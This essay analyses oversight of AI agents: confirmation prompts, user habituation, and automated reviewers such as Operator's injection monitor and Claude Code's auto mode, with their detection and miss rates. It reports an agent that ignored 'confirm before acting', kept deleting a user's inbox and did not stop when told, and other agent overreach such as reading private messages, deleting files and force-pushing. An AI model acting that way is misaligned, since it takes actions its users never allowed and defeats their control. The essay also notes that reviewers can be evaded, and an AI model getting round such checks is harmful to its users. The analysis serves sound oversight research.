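A user in watch mode has to notice a rare error without being told when to look. A confirmation shows the user what to check and when, which replaces a long watch with a few decisions. An automated reviewer is a model or classifier that checks the agent's actions or inputs in place of the user. Human-factors researchers have mostly tried instead to make people better at watching.

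### How often the agent asks

OpenAI trained Operator to ask for approval before finishing any action that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. On 607 test tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI also wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%.

ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% on a similar test. OpenAI called this an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. On actions OpenAI considered critical, the agent scored 100% for financial transactions and for changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

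These recall figures describe the agent, but the benefit also depends on the user. A confirmation stops a wrong action only if the agent asks and the user refuses:

share stopped = share of wrong actions the agent asks about × share of those requests the user refuses

If the agent asks for confirmation before 92% of wrong actions, users have to refuse about 98% of those requests to reduce the risk by 90%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the 90%, which may come from a different test than the 92%, but it seems to assume that users read nearly everything. A user who refuses 60% of wrong requests stops 55% of wrong actions, and a user who refuses 14% stops 13%. Experiments this year have found refusal rates close to both 60% and 14%.

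Operator's confirmations also depended on the model's judgement about when to ask. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* opens with a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A permission system outside the model, such as Claude Code's permission prompts, avoids this problem because the software holds back the action until the user answers.

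### Whether the user reads the request

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on designing approvals for agents, summarises older evidence that few people pay attention to or understand the permissions an app requests during installation. It also reports that people tend to accept a consent dialog without thinking if it resembles familiar boilerplate.

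Some warnings do work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings, which a browser shows when it can't verify that a connection is secure. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found lower rates in a field study of over 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's SSL warnings but only a third of Firefox's, and past a quarter or fewer of both browsers' malware and phishing warnings. But malware warnings are rare and usually signal a real threat, whereas an agent's requests are frequent and almost always harmless.

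Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading, since someone who judged every request perfectly would also approve 97% if the other 3% were bad.

Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

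The decline looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also weren't risking their own projects or data. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts by default. Even so, only a very large bias could explain the gap between 13.6% and the 98% that OpenAI's estimate seems to require.

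People describe their own habits more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The survey used a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

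Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve. This is weak evidence that people catch dangers, because a rejection may only mean that the user wants something done differently. But it shows that they read some requests closely enough to disagree. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and concerns something the user has an opinion about.

### What the request tells the user

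Some prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents had misused files or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). One such prompt asked for permission to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but can contain any code. Because people mostly post reports when something has gone wrong, the counts don't show how often prompts work.

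The equivalent in a browser is a request to click a button at some position on the page. A useful request would name the recipient, the amount or the data involved. Yan wrote every request in this form and tested whether people without a software background could use these requests to control an agent.

The participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven were overreach, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling or reading the user's private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94.1% of the necessary actions. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a response criterion (c) of about 0.7, so they could tell the two apart fairly well but leaned towards approving.

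This is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, although more than one difference could explain it. The requests were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and seven were bad. On the other hand, some of the overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have considered helpful. But 12 of the 34 let it read their private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, although the prompts described both actions beforehand and nothing in the day's tasks called for either.

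A clear request can also lack information the user needs to judge an action because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, that information may lie outside the action itself. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a shared document and later ask to invite a new person to it. The invitation looks harmless unless the user remembers the list. The paper also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

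### Asking less often

If habituation is the problem, fewer questions should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary systems, one that refers five of an agent's actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The paper argues that the second, which most people would consider safer, can be less safe because each routine question uses up attention the person needs for the dangerous one.

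Yan's experiment also tested asking people to review fewer actions. For a second group of 44 people, a model reviewed the 18 actions beforehand, allowed eight and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, which reviewed all 18 actions. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group's 40.3%.

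This result doesn't fit well with the theory that people approve bad requests because they see too many good ones. Seven of the ten questions concerned overreach, yet participants were no more likely to refuse. They may have taken the prompts as a formality, or seen the actions as reasonable favours. The session was also too short for much habituation, so asking less often could still help over weeks of use.

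A third group, of 35 people, wrote standing rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. In 114 of the 140 rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach the agent asked about. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

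Yan's participants might have done better if the reviewer had refused the actions itself. Suppose a reviewer detects 89% of dangerous actions. If it refers them to users who refuse 54% of them, as Yan's second group did, about 48% of all dangerous actions are stopped. If it blocks them without asking, 89% are stopped, but it also blocks some actions the user wanted.

### Operator's injection monitor

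When Operator's prompt injection monitor detected a possible attack, it paused the agent and prompted the user to choose whether to continue. The monitor caught all but one of 77 injection attempts by OpenAI's own testers (99% recall), and the one it missed, a borderline case, had not worked on Operator. On the same test set, 90% of the monitor's warnings were correct.

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so the 90% would not hold in ordinary browsing. In normal use, the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. If one screen in 100,000 contained a real attack, a user would see about 340 false warnings for each true one. At 20 screens per task, a false warning would interrupt roughly one task in 15, or fewer if the flagged screens came in clusters. Because nearly every warning would be false, users would have good reason to get into the habit of clicking "continue".

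The 99% is probably also too high an estimate of the monitor's recall on new attacks. OpenAI reports that it raised recall from 79% to 99% in one day after its testers discovered new techniques. Such fast updates are an advantage over a person, who can't be retrained in a day, but the 79% may be closer to what the monitor catches when a technique is new.

### Anthropic's automatic mode

When Anthropic's automatic mode blocks an action, it usually does so without asking the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode in March as a research preview, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its plans.

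In Claude Code, auto mode has two layers. A probe scans what the agent reads, such as files and web pages, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. A separate classifier then reviews each action that could do real damage before it happens. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so an attacker's text on a web page can't influence it directly, and the agent's explanations can't make a bad action sound reasonable.

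The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first decides whether to flag each action, erring towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions, which reduced wrongly blocked actions to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

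The share of dangerous actions it misses depends heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently soon after its release, using deliberately ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives their main result, which is much worse than any of Anthropic's own:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
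|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| The command planted in front of the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude did more than the user wanted | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

The 17% is based on nine missed actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Part of the 81% comes from the agent's edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Anthropic has strengthened the system since April. Outside researchers have since found ways to get past the reviewer, as Willison reported in August.

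The pattern in the table makes sense because the classifier can flag a command that sends passwords to an unknown server whatever the user asked for, but it has to infer what the user meant to tell whether an action goes too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change but had not mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

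Wang and colleagues think this limit is permanent because no model, however capable, can supply information that exists only in the user's head. They also argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the guard. Hiding the web page from the classifier answers much of this objection. They further argue that none of the 21 commercial systems they surveyed trusted a model alone to judge an action, but this soon became outdated when Anthropic made auto mode a default.

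Most of these error rates are for an agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude in Chrome's automatic mode works on the same principle, but its reviewer judges clicks and typed text. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* tells users to stay close, or to switch to manual approval, for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The extension also refuses some actions in every mode, including purchases and permanent deletions.

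### A person and a reviewer together

In Anthropic's planted-command study, human testers and auto mode judged the same 1,053 commands, so the results also show how much a person adds to an automated reviewer. Auto mode blocked 937 commands (89.0%). The testers refused six that auto mode would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The testers refused only six of those 116 commands. They would have refused about 16 if they had caught the reviewer's misses at the same rate as everything else. They probably did worse because the commands the reviewer missed also looked more innocent to people. The studies of dark patterns similarly found that people's and agents' blind spots overlap.

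Figures from real use are even more favourable to the automated reviewer, but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the sample includes only flagged sessions, so differences between the users or their work could account for some of the gap.

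Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded. But without a reviewer, only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, which is perhaps two attacks in the whole test. That is good news for users, but it left the reviewer so few attacks to stop that the test provides very little evidence of how well it works.

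### Keeping the watcher alert

Researchers on aviation and airport security have usually had to assume that a person will keep watching. One of their remedies is to hand the automated task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using a flight simulation like the one Parasuraman had used to demonstrate complacency, but with an automated system monitoring the engines.

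Over the first 40 minutes, participants in every group detected few of the failures. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. In the remaining 40 minutes, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose engines had stayed on automatic. The results were similar whether everyone got the task back or only those who had been monitoring badly.

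A browser agent could do something similar by leaving every twentieth email for the user to answer. This would also keep users familiar with their correspondence, which Bainbridge would have considered just as important. No published study appears to have tried it with a browser agent. Operator handed control to users for passwords and payments, but for security, not to keep them in practice. The experiment also ran for less than two hours with frequent failures, so it can't show whether ten minutes of manual work would still help a week later if nothing had gone wrong in between.

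Airports plant threats to keep screeners alert and to measure how well they do. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used four months of such data to study fatigue. Screeners detected fewer planted threats in longer sessions when bags came quickly, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes. The study had no comparison group without planted threats, so it doesn't show that planting improves detection. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment with newly trained screeners, who did better for a time after a burst of frequent threats with feedback.

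Anthropic's study planted a dangerous command only as a measurement. Each tester saw one, and there is no sign that the company used it to train them. To work as a remedy, planted errors would have to be much more frequent. If one action in 10,000 is really wrong, raising the rate of apparent errors to one in 100 takes about 100 fakes for every real error. At 20 actions per task, the user would meet a fake every five tasks, and about 99% of the errors they caught would be fake. Screeners accept this as part of their job, but someone who has asked an agent to sort their mail may not.

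Shorter watches have the strongest evidence behind them, since Mackworth's participants recovered completely after a half-hour break. They are also easy to arrange in a browser, because the agent can wait between batches. A user could watch it handle 50 emails, take a break and come back for the next 50. But breaks don't help a user who has stopped expecting errors.

Tesla drivers learned to answer escalating alerts sooner but also looked away more around the silent reminders. No one seems to have tested escalating alerts on people supervising browser agents. In the closest experiment, by Li and colleagues, more people noticed something wrong when the warnings were more intrusive. Their dialogue box appeared when the output was suspicious, whereas a car's reminder appears when the driver is inattentive. The dialogue box is probably more useful because it gives the user a reason to look at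 that moment.

### The case for keeping a watch mode

The best argument for a watch mode is that an attacker who gets past an automated reviewer can use the same trick on every user at once until the company fixes it. Users differ, so some may catch an attack that fools others. Even the testers in Anthropic's study, who did badly, stopped the planted command 143 times. Someone who sees an agent writing a resignation letter also has a much better chance of catching the attack than someone who has to interpret a line of code.

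A watching user can also catch actions that the agent should have asked about but didn't, which happened in 8% of the cases in Operator's test. A user may know, for instance, that the emails the agent is relabelling belong to a lawsuit. An automated reviewer has no access to this information, and the agent won't ask for confirmation if it classifies the step as routine.

Presence has some value even when the user isn't watching closely. If the agent stops whenever the user leaves, any confirmation or warning reaches someone who is at the screen and still remembers the task. A user who returns from lunch to six waiting requests will probably approve them all at once. Requiring the user to stay is a small burden if it applies only to a few minutes on a bank's website.

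### The case for dropping it

The case for dropping watch mode is that users' attention would do more good if spent on confirmation requests. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation before 92% of wrong actions, and a watching user notices a fifth of the remaining 8%. Watching then prevents 1.6 more wrong actions in every 100. If the company instead wrote clearer requests, and users refused ten percentage points more of the wrong actions they were asked about, that would prevent about nine more in every 100. ChatGPT agent asked at least 99.9% of the time before the payments and messages that OpenAI considered critical, so watching could prevent almost no more wrong actions there unless an attack kept the agent from asking.

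The figure of one fifth is a guess, and nobody has measured the real one. This is a reason to be wary of watch mode, because a company can list an attentive user among its safeguards without having to show how much that user catches. An automated reviewer has a published miss rate, and anyone can test it again after an update.

Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people for approval, but would rather not depend on either. He thinks agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm if something went wrong. For a browser agent, that means logging out of accounts the task doesn't need. The protection lasts for the whole session, even when nobody is watching.

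Users also abandon supervision they find too burdensome. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point either turned off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Someone who finds it tedious to watch an agent can likewise switch to a product that doesn't require it.
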